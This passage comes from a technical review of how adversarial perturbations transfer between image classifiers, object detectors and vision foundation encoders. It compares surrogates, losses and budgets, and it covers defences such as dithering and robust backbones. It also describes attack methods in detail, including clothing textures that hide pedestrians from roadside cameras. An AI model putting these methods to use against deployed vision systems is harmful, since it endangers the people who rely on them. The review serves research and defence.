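These results suggest, but don't establish, that classifiers are better surrogates than detectors. Lu and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD on a VGG-16 classifier to reduce the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone to 4.9, a loss of at least 73%. No single DAG perturbation reduced the mAP of R-FCN, which also has a ResNet backbone, by more than 8%.

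DAG, however, has no fixed budget and stops as soon as it has fooled its targets. On the ZFNet detector this took 47 iterations on average, and the resulting perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every colour value by 16, the limit that Lu and colleagues used, would produce a perturbation about 45 times as large. The VGG detector's perturbations were more than a third smaller than ZFNet's. Many of these changes would disappear if an evaluator saved the images as ordinary 8-bit files, which store only whole values.

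PGD has no such stopping rule, so it keeps raising the surrogate's loss after the label has changed. This makes little difference to the surrogate's accuracy but may help fool a victim model that responds more weakly to the same pattern. The small images in the 2020 study make the comparison even more uneven.

To separate the effect of perturbation size from that of the source model, an evaluator could remove DAG's stopping rule and let it use the full 16/255 budget. The loss would also have to include targets that DAG has already fooled, because otherwise the gradient vanishes once no target is classified correctly, and further iterations change nothing.

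### Larger perturbations from a segmentation network

A later test comes close to showing what larger perturbations would have done. *Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019) computed perturbations on DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network with an Xception-65 backbone, and tested them on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone. The study's default budget is 16/255. FGSM, which takes a single step that changes nearly every value by the full budget, lowered the detector's mAP from 69.2 on clean images to 43.1. MI-FGSM lowered it to 41.6 and DIM to 36.2.

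In the 2017 tests, DAG perturbations from the AlexNet FCN lowered a VGG Faster R-CNN's score by only 0.26 points, from 68.88 to 68.62, while the loss with FGSM was 26.1 points. Both tests used VOC images and a segmentation network with a different backbone from the detector's. The surrogates and the detectors' training data differ, but the hundredfold gap suggests that the size of the perturbation was much of the reason DAG transferred so poorly.

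The DIM result, a 48% reduction in the detector's score, is also closer to what classifier-crafted perturbations achieve. At 16/255, the combined classifier attack that Zeng and colleagues tested reduced the score of another Faster R-CNN by 63% on VOC images. That attack adds several techniques to the basic method, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about whether a classifier or a segmentation network is the better surrogate.

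The new attack in *Regional Homogeneity* did the most damage, leaving the detector at 31.6. Li and colleagues had noticed that perturbations computed on adversarially trained classifiers form coarser, more regular patterns than those from ordinary classifiers. They built a small module that takes the surrogate's gradient and makes the values within each region of the image more alike. By default, each column of pixels is a region. The module has so few parameters that, after training on thousands of images, its output hardly depends on the image. An input of zeros therefore produces a universal perturbation, a set of vertical stripes that the attacker can add to any image.

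Li and colleagues didn't test the detector with random stripes or noise, but they did test an adversarially trained classifier this way. Randomly chosen stripes raised the classifier's error rate by 14.0 percentage points, and the learned ones raised it by 24.6. If the detector responds similarly, stripes in general could account for more than half of its performance loss under the striped perturbation.

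### Attacking a detector's features

The choice of loss may matter as much as the choice of surrogate. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, present Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), a generator trained against a Faster R-CNN. Its training combines DAG's loss on the proposals with a second loss on the backbone's features:

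$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Fea}}=\sum_{m}\lVert A_m\circ(X_m-R_m)\rVert_2$$

$X_m$ is the feature map of one of two middle layers, $R_m$ is a random map fixed before training, and $A_m$ gives a weight for each position. Lowering this loss makes the features resemble the random map. To compute the weights, UEA adds up the scores of the proposals that cover a pixel and divides by the total number of proposals. If 100 of 300 proposals cover a car with a score of 0.9 each, the weight there is 0.3. A patch of sky under three proposals with scores of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.001, so changing the features there barely lowers the loss.

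Wei and colleagues tested both attacks on the VOC 2007 test set, with SSD300, a one-stage detector, as the black-box victim. The scores are mAP out of 100.

| Attack | Seconds per image | SSD300 (victim) | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68 | 70 |
| DAG | 9.3 | 64 | 5 |
| UEA | 0.01 | 20 | 5 |

Both attacks damaged the surrogate equally, but the transfer rate was 0.06 for DAG and 0.74 for UEA, so an attack built on a detector can transfer well. Wei and colleagues say DAG failed because SSD300 doesn't use region proposals. That can't be the whole reason, since DAG also failed to transfer between Faster R-CNN models with different backbones, all of which use proposals.

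When trained with DAG's loss alone, the generator still worked on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300 until the feature loss was added. This comparison keeps the generator and surrogate the same, so it is better evidence for the feature loss than the comparison with DAG itself. Dispersion reduction also attacks a middle layer, but in a classifier, and its perturbations transferred to detectors too.

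The UEA results don't show whether detectors or classifiers are better surrogates, because both attacks in the table use Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Neither attack has a fixed pixel budget, and Wei and colleagues judge the visibility of the changes from a few example pictures, so part of UEA's advantage may come from larger perturbations. SSD300 and the surrogate also both use VGG-16, which makes the test easier than one against an unrelated detector.

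### Looking for a comparison at equal budgets

Several later studies fix the budget, but none of them runs both kinds of attack on the same victim under the same conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on seven detectors and tested each set on all seven, using 500 COCO images, a budget of 10/255 and at most 10 iterations. On average, perturbations computed on the other six detectors reduced each detector's mAP by between 4.4% and 11.1%. At the same budget, the combined classifier attack in Zeng and colleagues' tests reduced a Faster R-CNN's score by 39%. However, Nguyen and colleagues used a targeted attack, designed to change an object's label to a chosen class rather than to lower mAP. Even when the perturbations were computed on the same detector they were tested on, mAP fell by only 8% to 43%.

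The attack's aim also made a large difference in the same evaluation. With direct access to Faster R-CNN, the targeted attack reduced its score by 22%, while an untargeted attack on the detector's training loss reduced it by 56% with the same budget and number of iterations. Nguyen and colleagues didn't include the untargeted attack in their transfer tests, though it would have been a fairer comparison with PGD on a classifier. The single-surrogate attacks that rarely succeeded for Cai and colleagues were also targeted.

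The 2025 PGD test in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* is a closer match for the 2020 study by Lu and colleagues, because both attacks could change a pixel by at most 20 before clipping. The 2025 test used 10 steps of size 2, and the shorter PGD run in the 2020 study used 20 steps of size 1. Detector-built perturbations removed 16% of the victim's mAP in the 2025 test, while classifier-built perturbations left Faster R-CNN at 9.7 mAP in the 2020 study, a loss of at least 46%. Of the available comparisons, this one favours classifiers most clearly. But the victim had a MobileNet backbone in the 2025 test and a ResNet-50 in the 2020 test, and the 2020 images were much smaller.

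In the 2025 study, adding guidance from an ImageNet classifier to the detector-built perturbation lowered the victim's score slightly further, from 45.0 to 43.3 mAP. This measures what the classifier adds to a detector, but doesn't show how well an attack built on a classifier alone would work. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares perturbations from detectors with those from instance segmentation models, but its surrogates don't include classifiers.

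Some evidence also counts against a general advantage for classifiers. In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, PGD perturbations from a DETR model lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about 18 points, a far larger drop than DAG caused in R-FCN. The available results therefore don't support ranking either source above the other.

An evaluator could compare the two by using a ResNet-50 classifier and a ResNet-50 detector as surrogates to perturb the same full-size images, with the same untargeted method, budget and number of steps. Attacking each surrogate once with its ordinary loss and once with a feature loss would separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the loss. The victims should include at least one detector without a ResNet backbone, because the surrogate detector's backbone may resemble a ResNet-50 victim's more closely than the classifier's does. Until someone runs such a test, it is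 safer to attack a detector using both kinds of surrogate and report the larger drop in accuracy.

### From detector patches to transformer classifiers

Attacks developed for detectors can also be tried on classifiers. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for making patches that hide people from convolutional detectors. The method bends the patch during training to imitate creases in clothing. They applied it to four vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and relate the squares to each other through attention. They had fine-tuned each transformer to decide whether an image cropped from COCO shows a person.

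The patches made the classifiers miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The most resistant model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ordinary ImageNet. An otherwise similar model pretrained on ordinary ImageNet missed 66.40%.

Cools and colleagues describe their work as transferring patches from convolutional networks to transformers, and their introduction mentions patches made on the detector YOLOv5. Their method section, however, describes training patches against the transformers, and the results list a separate number of training steps for each model, from 3,024 to 5,328. The study therefore shows that the training technique also works on transformers, which is a weaker claim than saying that a finished patch transfers to them. Its only example of a patch transferring between models is a single picture, in which a patch made for one transformer lowered another's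 probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because the patches were large. Cools and colleagues resized them to between 30% and 60% of the image, enough to cover much of a person, and left a comparison with random patches to future work. The rate also counts people whom a model misses without any patch. One of the four models had a recall of 68.58% in the fine-tuning results, so it missed about 31% of people in clean pictures. The attack's success rate against this model was 65.17%, so the patch may have caused only about half of those errors. However, the attack results list the same model's clean accuracy as 94.2%, which would mean the patch caused most of them.

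## Checking how much a shared backbone explains

In the 2017 tests by Xie and colleagues, perturbations from a VGG segmentation network harmed a VGG detector far more than perturbations from a detector with another backbone did. The usual explanation is that a perturbation changes features that the surrogate and the victim both inherited from the same pretrained network, so every head that uses those features fails. The evidence for this explanation is strong when developers freeze the pretrained weights. When they retrain the whole detector, inherited features explain only part of the transfer, and some of the largest recorded performance losses occurred between models that shared no weights.

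### What two backbones can share

Two backbones can share an architecture, pretrained weights or pretraining data. Sharing pretrained weights implies sharing the other two, but the reverse isn't true. Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different random initializations share an architecture and a dataset but no weights. A VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet share only the data.

Let $f$ be the surrogate's pretrained backbone and $f'$ the victim's backbone after fine-tuning. The hypothesis requires that

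$$f'(x+\delta)-f'(x)\;\approx\;f(x+\delta)-f(x)$$

and that the victim's head relies on the features that moved. Fine-tuning leaves the architecture alone and can't change which images the network saw in pretraining, although new images may dilute their influence. What it does change is the weights. If the developer freezes the backbone, $f'$ equals $f$ and the two sides match exactly. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains small added matrices, probably keeps them close. Full fine-tuning can move them far apart.

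Papers often use terms that blur these distinctions. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) reports that perturbations transfer more easily between detectors with the same backbone "structure", which refers only to architecture. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses "cross-backbone transferability" both for transfer between different backbones under one detection algorithm and for transfer between different algorithms on one backbone.

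### Crossing backbones with heads

The most direct test compares a surrogate that shares only the victim's backbone with one that shares only its head. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* includes such comparisons for 11 detectors and instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on the BDD100k driving dataset. The attack was PGD with 40 steps at 16/255, computed on each model in turn. The table shows its effect on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scored 30.2 mAP on clean images. PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones.

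| Surrogate | Backbone | Head | mAP left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | same | different | 0.34 | 99% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | deeper ResNet | different | 3.6 | 88% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | deeper ResNet | same | 5.7 | 81% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | same | adds masks | 8.8 | 71% |
| RetinaNet, PVT | transformer | different | 11.8 | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | transformer | same | 18.4 | 39% |
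| Mask2Former, Swin-T | transformer | different | 24.7 | 18% |

Sharing the head made little difference. Perturbations from the Swin-T Faster R-CNN removed 39% of the victim's score and 41% of the score of a RetinaNet with the same ResNet-50 backbone. The backbone mattered much more, but the ResNet-101 results suggest that inherited weights aren't the main reason. ResNet-101 differs from ResNet-50 in depth and its weights were trained separately, yet both ResNet-101 surrogates did more damage than the Mask R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone like the victim's. Similar architecture, ImageNet pretraining and the shared BDD100k training images could all contribute to the transfer.

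Some surrogates also produce stronger perturbations than others. The score of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone fell from 31.8 to 11.5 under perturbations from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet, but only to 22.4 under those from Mask2Former, which also uses Swin-T. Mask2Former's perturbations were weak against every target, removing 30% of the Swin-T detector's score and 18% of the ResNet-50 detector's. A matching backbone therefore helped, but not enough to make up for the weak attack.

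In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) combined each of two backbones with each of three detection heads, using adversarially trained detectors and a perturbation budget of 4/255. A Faster R-CNN with the newer convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-T, had an AP of 55.4 on clean images at an IoU of 0.5. Perturbations from a one-stage detector with the same backbone lowered it to 36.3, and those from a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered it to 41.0. For DN-DETR (a descendant of DETR) with a ResNet-50 backbone, a matching backbone gave an advantage of only one or two points. Both crossing studies used detectors as surrogates, so neither tested perturbations crafted on classifiers.

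### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied architecture and pretraining separately in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*. Their models are image classifiers, not object detectors, and label a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They trained 60 models by combining six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training data. They then computed perturbations on each model at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. An attack succeeds if the victim model labels a manipulated image as real after classifying it correctly without the perturbation.

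The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, compared with otherwise matched pairs without it. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks. CW-EOT optimises a perturbation to remain effective under small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
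| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

An evaluator who ran only AutoAttack would conclude that the backbone matters most, while CW-EOT points to pretraining and training data.

Part of the pretraining effect must come from something other than inherited weights. Of the 870 matched comparisons behind that row, 750 involve a surrogate and a victim with different backbones, which can't share weights. Even if shared pretraining raised the success rate from 0% to 100% in all of the other 120, that would add only 14 points to the average, and the effect under CW-EOT was 21 points.

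The AutoAttack results suggest that sharing both backbone and pretraining helps transfer more than sharing the backbone alone. Pairs with different pretraining had average success rates of 2% to 3%. Only a sixth of those pairs share a backbone, so even if the attack failed on all the others, that sixth averaged at most about 18%. Across all pairs with a common backbone, the average was between 21% and 32%, depending on the backbone, so those that also shared pretraining must have averaged at least 27%. These pairs presumably shared initial weights as well as pretraining data, and this design can't separate the two effects. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs.

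A shared backbone isn't necessary for transfer either. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the victim's backbone or was trained on the same complete set of manipulated images. For each picture, they then used the most effective remaining perturbation, which fooled the victims on 64% of pictures on average. An attacker without feedback on which perturbation works would do worse.

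### Transfer and failure in the classifier tests

The 2020 study by Lu and colleagues is the strongest evidence that inherited weights aren't the whole explanation. None of its 21 classifier-victim pairs shared a backbone, yet dispersion reduction on VGG-16 removed at least 86% of Faster R-CNN's score. Even a related architecture didn't reliably improve transfer. Under plain PGD, VGG-16 perturbations lowered the score of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN more than ResNet-152 perturbations did.

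Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, found that perturbations can fail to transfer even when the classifier and the target model's backbone have the same architecture. They computed perturbations on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 classifiers. The perturbations had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet with ResNet-50 backbones, or on Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone.

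This null result is weak evidence because Gurbaxani and Mishra present example pictures instead of detection scores. Two of their three attacks were targeted, and two search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which tends to leave little margin for fooling another model. They give the FGSM budget as 0.3 without a scale. That could mean 77/255, which is easily visible, or only 0.3 of one step on the 0–255 scale.

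They attribute the failure to detectors cropping each object before classifying it, which they think destroys the adversarial pattern. When they removed one row of pixels from an adversarial picture, the classifier's confidence in the target label, "tennis ball", dropped from 76% to 50%. After they removed two columns as well, the classifier again labeled it "golden retriever". But Faster R-CNN crops the feature map rather than the image, and RetinaNet doesn't crop at all. Resizing the picture to the detector's input size is a more plausible cause.

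### An experiment that would separate the causes

An evaluator could compute perturbations on one ImageNet ResNet-50 classifier and test them on victims with five different backbones.

| Victim's backbone | Architecture | Starting weights | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's own pretrained network | same | same | same |
| ResNet-50, new ImageNet training run | same | different | same |
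| ResNet-50, pretrained on other images | same | different | different |
| VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet | different | different | same |
| VGG-16, pretrained on other images | different | different | different |

Each backbone would get the same heads, such as Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCN, and the same fine-tuning on the same images. If inherited weights cause the transfer, victims built on the surrogate's own network should lose much more accuracy than those built on a newly trained ResNet-50. If both lose about the same amount and the VGG-16 victims lose less, architecture is the better explanation. A gap between the backbones pretrained on ImageNet and the others would point to the pretraining data.

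Testing the first backbone both frozen and fully fine-tuned would show how quickly the effect of inherited weights fades. Every configuration would need several training runs.

### Attacks on frozen encoders

The clearest case for the hypothesis is a foundation encoder, a large pretrained network that many developers reuse under different heads without changing its weights. DINOv2, for example, is a vision transformer trained without labels. It outputs one vector for each small patch of the image (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token).

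Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack these vectors without using any head. Their method runs PGD to minimise

$$\cos\left(f(x')-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\right)$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $\mu$ the average feature vector over a sample of training images. Subtracting $\mu$ matters because some encoders' features all point in roughly the same direction, which would make even unrelated images look similar.

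They trained a classification head and a segmentation head on a frozen DINOv2, using PASCAL VOC, and compared this attack with attacks on each head's own loss. The perturbations were small, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale.

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 |
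| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one task's loss have limited effect on other tasks, but their results support this only for the attack on the segmentation loss, which left 40.6% of the classifications correct. The attack on the classification loss removed three quarters of the segmentation score. So even with an identical backbone, the damage to a second head depends on which features the attack changes. Attacking the patch tokens harmed both tasks almost as much as the attacks designed for each task.

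In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) target the attention layers of vision transformers, including CLIP's image encoder. The matrix $A$ contains the attention weights between patches on the clean image, and $A'$ is the corresponding matrix for the perturbed image. Their attack lowers the sum of the products $A_{rc}A'_{rc}$, which pushes attention away from the patches that originally received most of it. A second loss moves the encoder's output away from its clean value.

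At a budget of 8/255, the attention loss alone lowered the mIoU of a DINOv2 segmenter from 0.420 to 0.008. The output loss alone lowered it to 0.026, and an attack on the segmentation output itself lowered it to 0.010. The output loss worked better for classification. With a ViT-B/16 and a budget of 2/255, it succeeded on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for the attention loss. Silva and colleagues suggest that segmentation depends more on the relations between patches, which attention encodes, while classification depends on the overall representation.

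### How fine-tuning and a change of encoder affect these attacks

Researchers can test whether the vulnerability comes from inherited weights by fine-tuning the model. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on public encoders and tested them on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. On ten easily distinguished classes, accuracy under the feature attack was 0.2% for the unmodified DINOv2, 10.4% for the LoRA version and 92.4% for the fully fine-tuned version. Across three encoders and two kinds of attack, fully fine-tuned models had accuracies between 75.7% and 92.4%.

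*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that perturbations an attacker computes on a public encoder still work after the encoder is fine-tuned. Given the DINOv2 results, that assumption is reasonable for LoRA but doubtful for full fine-tuning. Many conventional detectors are fully or almost fully fine-tuned, so inherited weights may explain less of the transfer to them.

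The attack usually fails when the encoder changes. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found that attacks rarely transferred between them and that transfer followed no clear pattern, even though most of the encoders had the same general architecture and were trained on ImageNet. In retrieval tests by Silva and colleagues, the combined attack stopped CLIP from ranking a correct caption first for 99% of images, but for only 6% with a version of CLIP that had a ResNet-101 image encoder.

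These failures contrast with the strong transfer between ResNet detectors on BDD100k. The perturbation budget may be part of the reason, since the driving tests allowed changes of 16/255. The encoders' training methods were also quite different, whereas the detectors shared a task and a fine-tuning dataset.

### Dithering as a defence for frozen encoders

A developer who can't retrain an encoder can still change the images it receives. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a technique for printing pictures with few colours. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of $K$ levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels that it hasn't processed yet. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the neighbours together become 27.5 darker. If a perturbation raises the 100 to 103, the value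 still becomes 127.5, and only the error passed on changes. A blur then smooths the speckle that dithering creates.

The defence was tested on a frozen DINOv2 against perturbations of up to 3/255. The strongest of three attacks averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

| Processing | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
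| None | 94.9 | 0.4 | 79.3 | 21.3 |
| Blur only | 90.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 57.5 |
| Three-level dithering only | 91.7 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 |

Blurring alone gives most of the protection, and dithering adds about ten points of accuracy and seven of mIoU. On clean images, the combined defence lowers accuracy by four points and mIoU by seven.

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. Accuracy with the combined defence fell only to 77.3%, but a stronger adaptive attack might lower it further. Their attack simulated the dithering with an approximate gradient and, as described, left out the blur, which an attacker could easily differentiate through. When the attack simulated dithering at every step, it became so weak that even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy. The tests also stop at 3/255 and don't include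 an object detector.

### Does a robust backbone protect a detector?

If a detector can inherit a weakness from its backbone, it might also inherit robustness. Li, Chen and Hu tested this by starting detectors from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on perturbed COCO images, with the backbone's learning rate at a tenth of its usual value. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, first on clean images and then under a white-box attack of 20 PGD steps at 4/255. FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors.

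| Training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone raised both scores for all three detectors. Replacing the ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T improved Faster R-CNN further, to 55.4 on clean images and 32.4 under attack. The three types of head scored within a few points of each other under attack, which fits the crossing results. Every robust detector still scored well below an ordinary one on clean images.

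How much of a backbone's robustness survives depends on how the detector is fine-tuned. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with the AdamW optimiser at several backbone learning rates. Under attack at 8/255, the detector scored 30.0 with the robust backbone frozen, 32.2 at a tenth of the usual rate and 21.2 at the full rate. An ordinary backbone scored 20.0 at the full rate, so fine-tuning at that rate had erased nearly all of the robust backbone's advantage. With SGD instead of AdamW, the robust backbone kept most of its advantage even at the full rate, scoring 29.0.

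All of these detectors also received adversarial training on detection images, so the results don't show how much a robust backbone would help after ordinary fine-tuning. The attacks were white-box, so a developer would have to test separately whether a robust backbone stops perturbations crafted on a classifier.

Claims about robust detectors also need checking with a strong attack. An earlier defence, AARD, had a reported AP of 41.5 under attack. When Li, Chen and Hu reran the attack on its released model with the same budget but a PGD step a quarter as large, AP dropped to 0.7. AARD included a component that recognised adversarial images, and several small steps could evade that component when a single large step could not.

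## Comparing two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

The form of the attack affects which family of detectors resists best. When perturbations were crafted on classifiers, YOLOv3 kept the most mAP of the five detectors that Lu and colleagues tested in 2020, while DETR lost more than Faster R-CNN in the GAMA tests by Aich and colleagues. Faint perturbations crafted on one DETR model severely degrade other DETR models and can roughly halve Faster R-CNN's score. Patches crafted on YOLO models often have little effect on Faster R-CNN.

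Two studies found opposite results for transfer from one-stage YOLO models to the two-stage Faster R-CNN. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used YOLO models to make clothing textures, and Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in at most 30% of images. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) used YOLOv8x to compute faint perturbations that removed about 81% of a Faster R-CNN's mAP.

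In the table, "score lost" is the share of the victim's clean mAP or AP that the attack removed, and "missed" is the share of images in which the victim failed to detect the pedestrian.

| Study | Surrogate | Victim | Attack form | Budget | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues | Multi-label ResNet-152 classifier | Faster R-CNN | Classifier-crafted (BIA) | 10/255 | Score lost | 45% |
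| Aich and colleagues | Multi-label ResNet-152 classifier | DETR | Classifier-crafted (BIA) | 10/255 | Score lost | 66% |
| Nazeri and colleagues | DETR | Other DETR models | Faint, PGD | 10/255 | Score lost, KITTI | 85–91% |
| Nazeri and colleagues | DETR | Faster R-CNN | Faint, PGD | 10/255 | Score lost, KITTI | 47–50% |
| *Corrupting Attention* | DETR | DINO | Faint, on attention | 8/255 | Score lost | 75% |
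| *Corrupting Attention* | DINO | DETR | Faint, on attention | 8/255 | Score lost | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Faint, targeted | 10/255 | Score lost | 10% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | YOLOv3 | DETR | Faint, targeted | 10/255 | Score lost | 8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DETR | YOLOv3 | Faint, targeted | 10/255 | Score lost | 5% |
| Pham and colleagues | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | Faint, inside boxes | No pixel limit | Score lost | 81% |
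| Pham and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8x | Faint, inside boxes | No pixel limit | Score lost | 65% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO | Faster R-CNN | Clothing texture | Unbounded | Missed | 4–30% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO | Deformable DETR | Clothing texture | Unbounded | Missed | 16–62% |
| Huang and colleagues | Deformable DETR | YOLO | Clothing texture | Unbounded | Missed | 74–75% |

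### Four DETR models and a Faster R-CNN

Nazeri and colleagues computed perturbations on four DETR models and tested each set on the other three and on one Faster R-CNN. Among the DETR models, PGD's transfer rates were 94% to 109% on COCO and 90% to 110% on KITTI. Transfer rates to Faster R-CNN ranged from 51% to 71% on COCO and 72% to 106% on KITTI, depending on the attack and the surrogate.

On KITTI, the PGD perturbations removed 26 to 28 of Faster R-CNN's 55.3 AP points, a large drop even though transfer to this detector was described as limited. With the one-step FGSM attack, the gap between the detector families almost disappears. On COCO, perturbations from the smallest DETR transferred to the largest DETR at a rate of 65% and to Faster R-CNN at 67%.

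The high rates among the DETR models are weak evidence about transformer detectors in general, because the four models are nearly the same. Two have a ResNet-50 backbone and two have a ResNet-101. One model in each pair has a modified last backbone stage that gives the transformer a finer feature map. Everything after the backbone has the same design, and on KITTI all four had the same training recipe. The study has no Faster R-CNN surrogate and no YOLO model, so it can't show whether DETR is easier or harder to attack with perturbations from other detector families.

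One comparison suggests that tailoring an attack to DETR makes it transfer less well. Nazeri and colleagues designed an attack that also raises the box losses of DETR's intermediate decoder layers. It transferred to other DETR models at rates of 87% to nearly 100%, but to Faster R-CNN at only 44%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a wrong class, transferred to Faster R-CNN at 67% from the same surrogate. Faster R-CNN lost about 15 points of AP under the tailored attack and 21 under Carlini–Wagner. However, neither attack has a fixed perturbation budget, so the tailored perturbations may have been smaller.

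### From DETR to DINO

DINO is a descendant of DETR and is unrelated to the DINOv2 encoder. It replaces DETR's global attention with deformable attention, in which each cell of the feature map draws on only a few points sampled at learned positions.

*Corrupting Attention* presents an attack on this part of the detector. The attack finds the cells inside the detected boxes, takes their raw attention scores in the last encoder layer, and sets a corrupted version of those scores as the target. PGD then changes the image until the scores approach the target. In the simplest version, all target scores are equal. For the street photograph, which DETR reduces to 589 cells, a cell on the car would then give each cell a weight of 1/589 instead of concentrating on the rest of the car. The attack doesn't use the detector's boxes or classes after it has found the cells.

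Perturbations from a ResNet-50 DETR lowered a ResNet-50 DINO from 49.2 to 12.2 mAP, and those from DINO lowered DETR from 42.1 to 12.4. AFOG, an earlier attack that instead raises the detection loss, lowered DINO to 17.8 and DETR to 13.2. Both kinds of perturbation transfer between detectors that use different kinds of attention. The shared ResNet-50 architecture probably helps them transfer, and the study includes no transfer tests between detectors with different backbones.

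The same study quotes an earlier paper's results for five transferred attacks at 16/255. The attacks removed 32% to 70% of the ResNet-50 DETR's score but only 11% to 26% of the score of a DINO with a large Swin backbone, so two transformer detectors can differ as much as detectors from separate families. The cause is unclear because the two models differ in backbone, attention and clean accuracy, and the quoted table doesn't list the surrogates.

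### Clothing textures across families

Huang and colleagues designed their texture to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. It covers about 85% of the body, and they optimised it on people rendered in many poses and from many camera positions. An attack succeeds if the detector gives the person the wrong class, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or a box with an IoU of 0.5 or less.

Textures transferred best within the YOLO family, with a YOLOv5 texture succeeding on YOLOv2 in 87.05% of images. YOLO textures succeeded on Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90% of images. Textures from Deformable DETR, a version of DETR with deformable attention, succeeded on YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of images, compared with 16.19% to 61.90% for YOLO textures on Deformable DETR.

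White, grey and random-noise clothing textures, used as controls, "succeeded" on Faster R-CNN in 5.5% to 6.3% of images, so the lowest rate of 3.81% is no better than that of an ordinary white shirt. The success rate also depends heavily on the IoU threshold. White clothing succeeds on this detector in 72% of images if a correct box must have an IoU of at least 0.9.

The study's results for transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN are inconsistent. A separate table gives the YOLOv2 texture a success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, far above the range of 3.81% to 29.90% reported elsewhere. The study does not explain the difference. Different sample sizes are an unlikely reason, because all these percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525.

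Seven older patches in the same table, also made on YOLOv2, support the lower range. They succeeded in 40% to 69% of images on YOLOv2 and 20% to 30% on Faster R-CNN. The evidence for weak transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN therefore doesn't depend on the disputed texture, though the patches still succeeded far more often on Faster R-CNN than plain clothing did.

### Perturbations inside the detected boxes

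Pham and colleagues attack the sum of a detector's losses for position, objectness and class. Each step changes the image by

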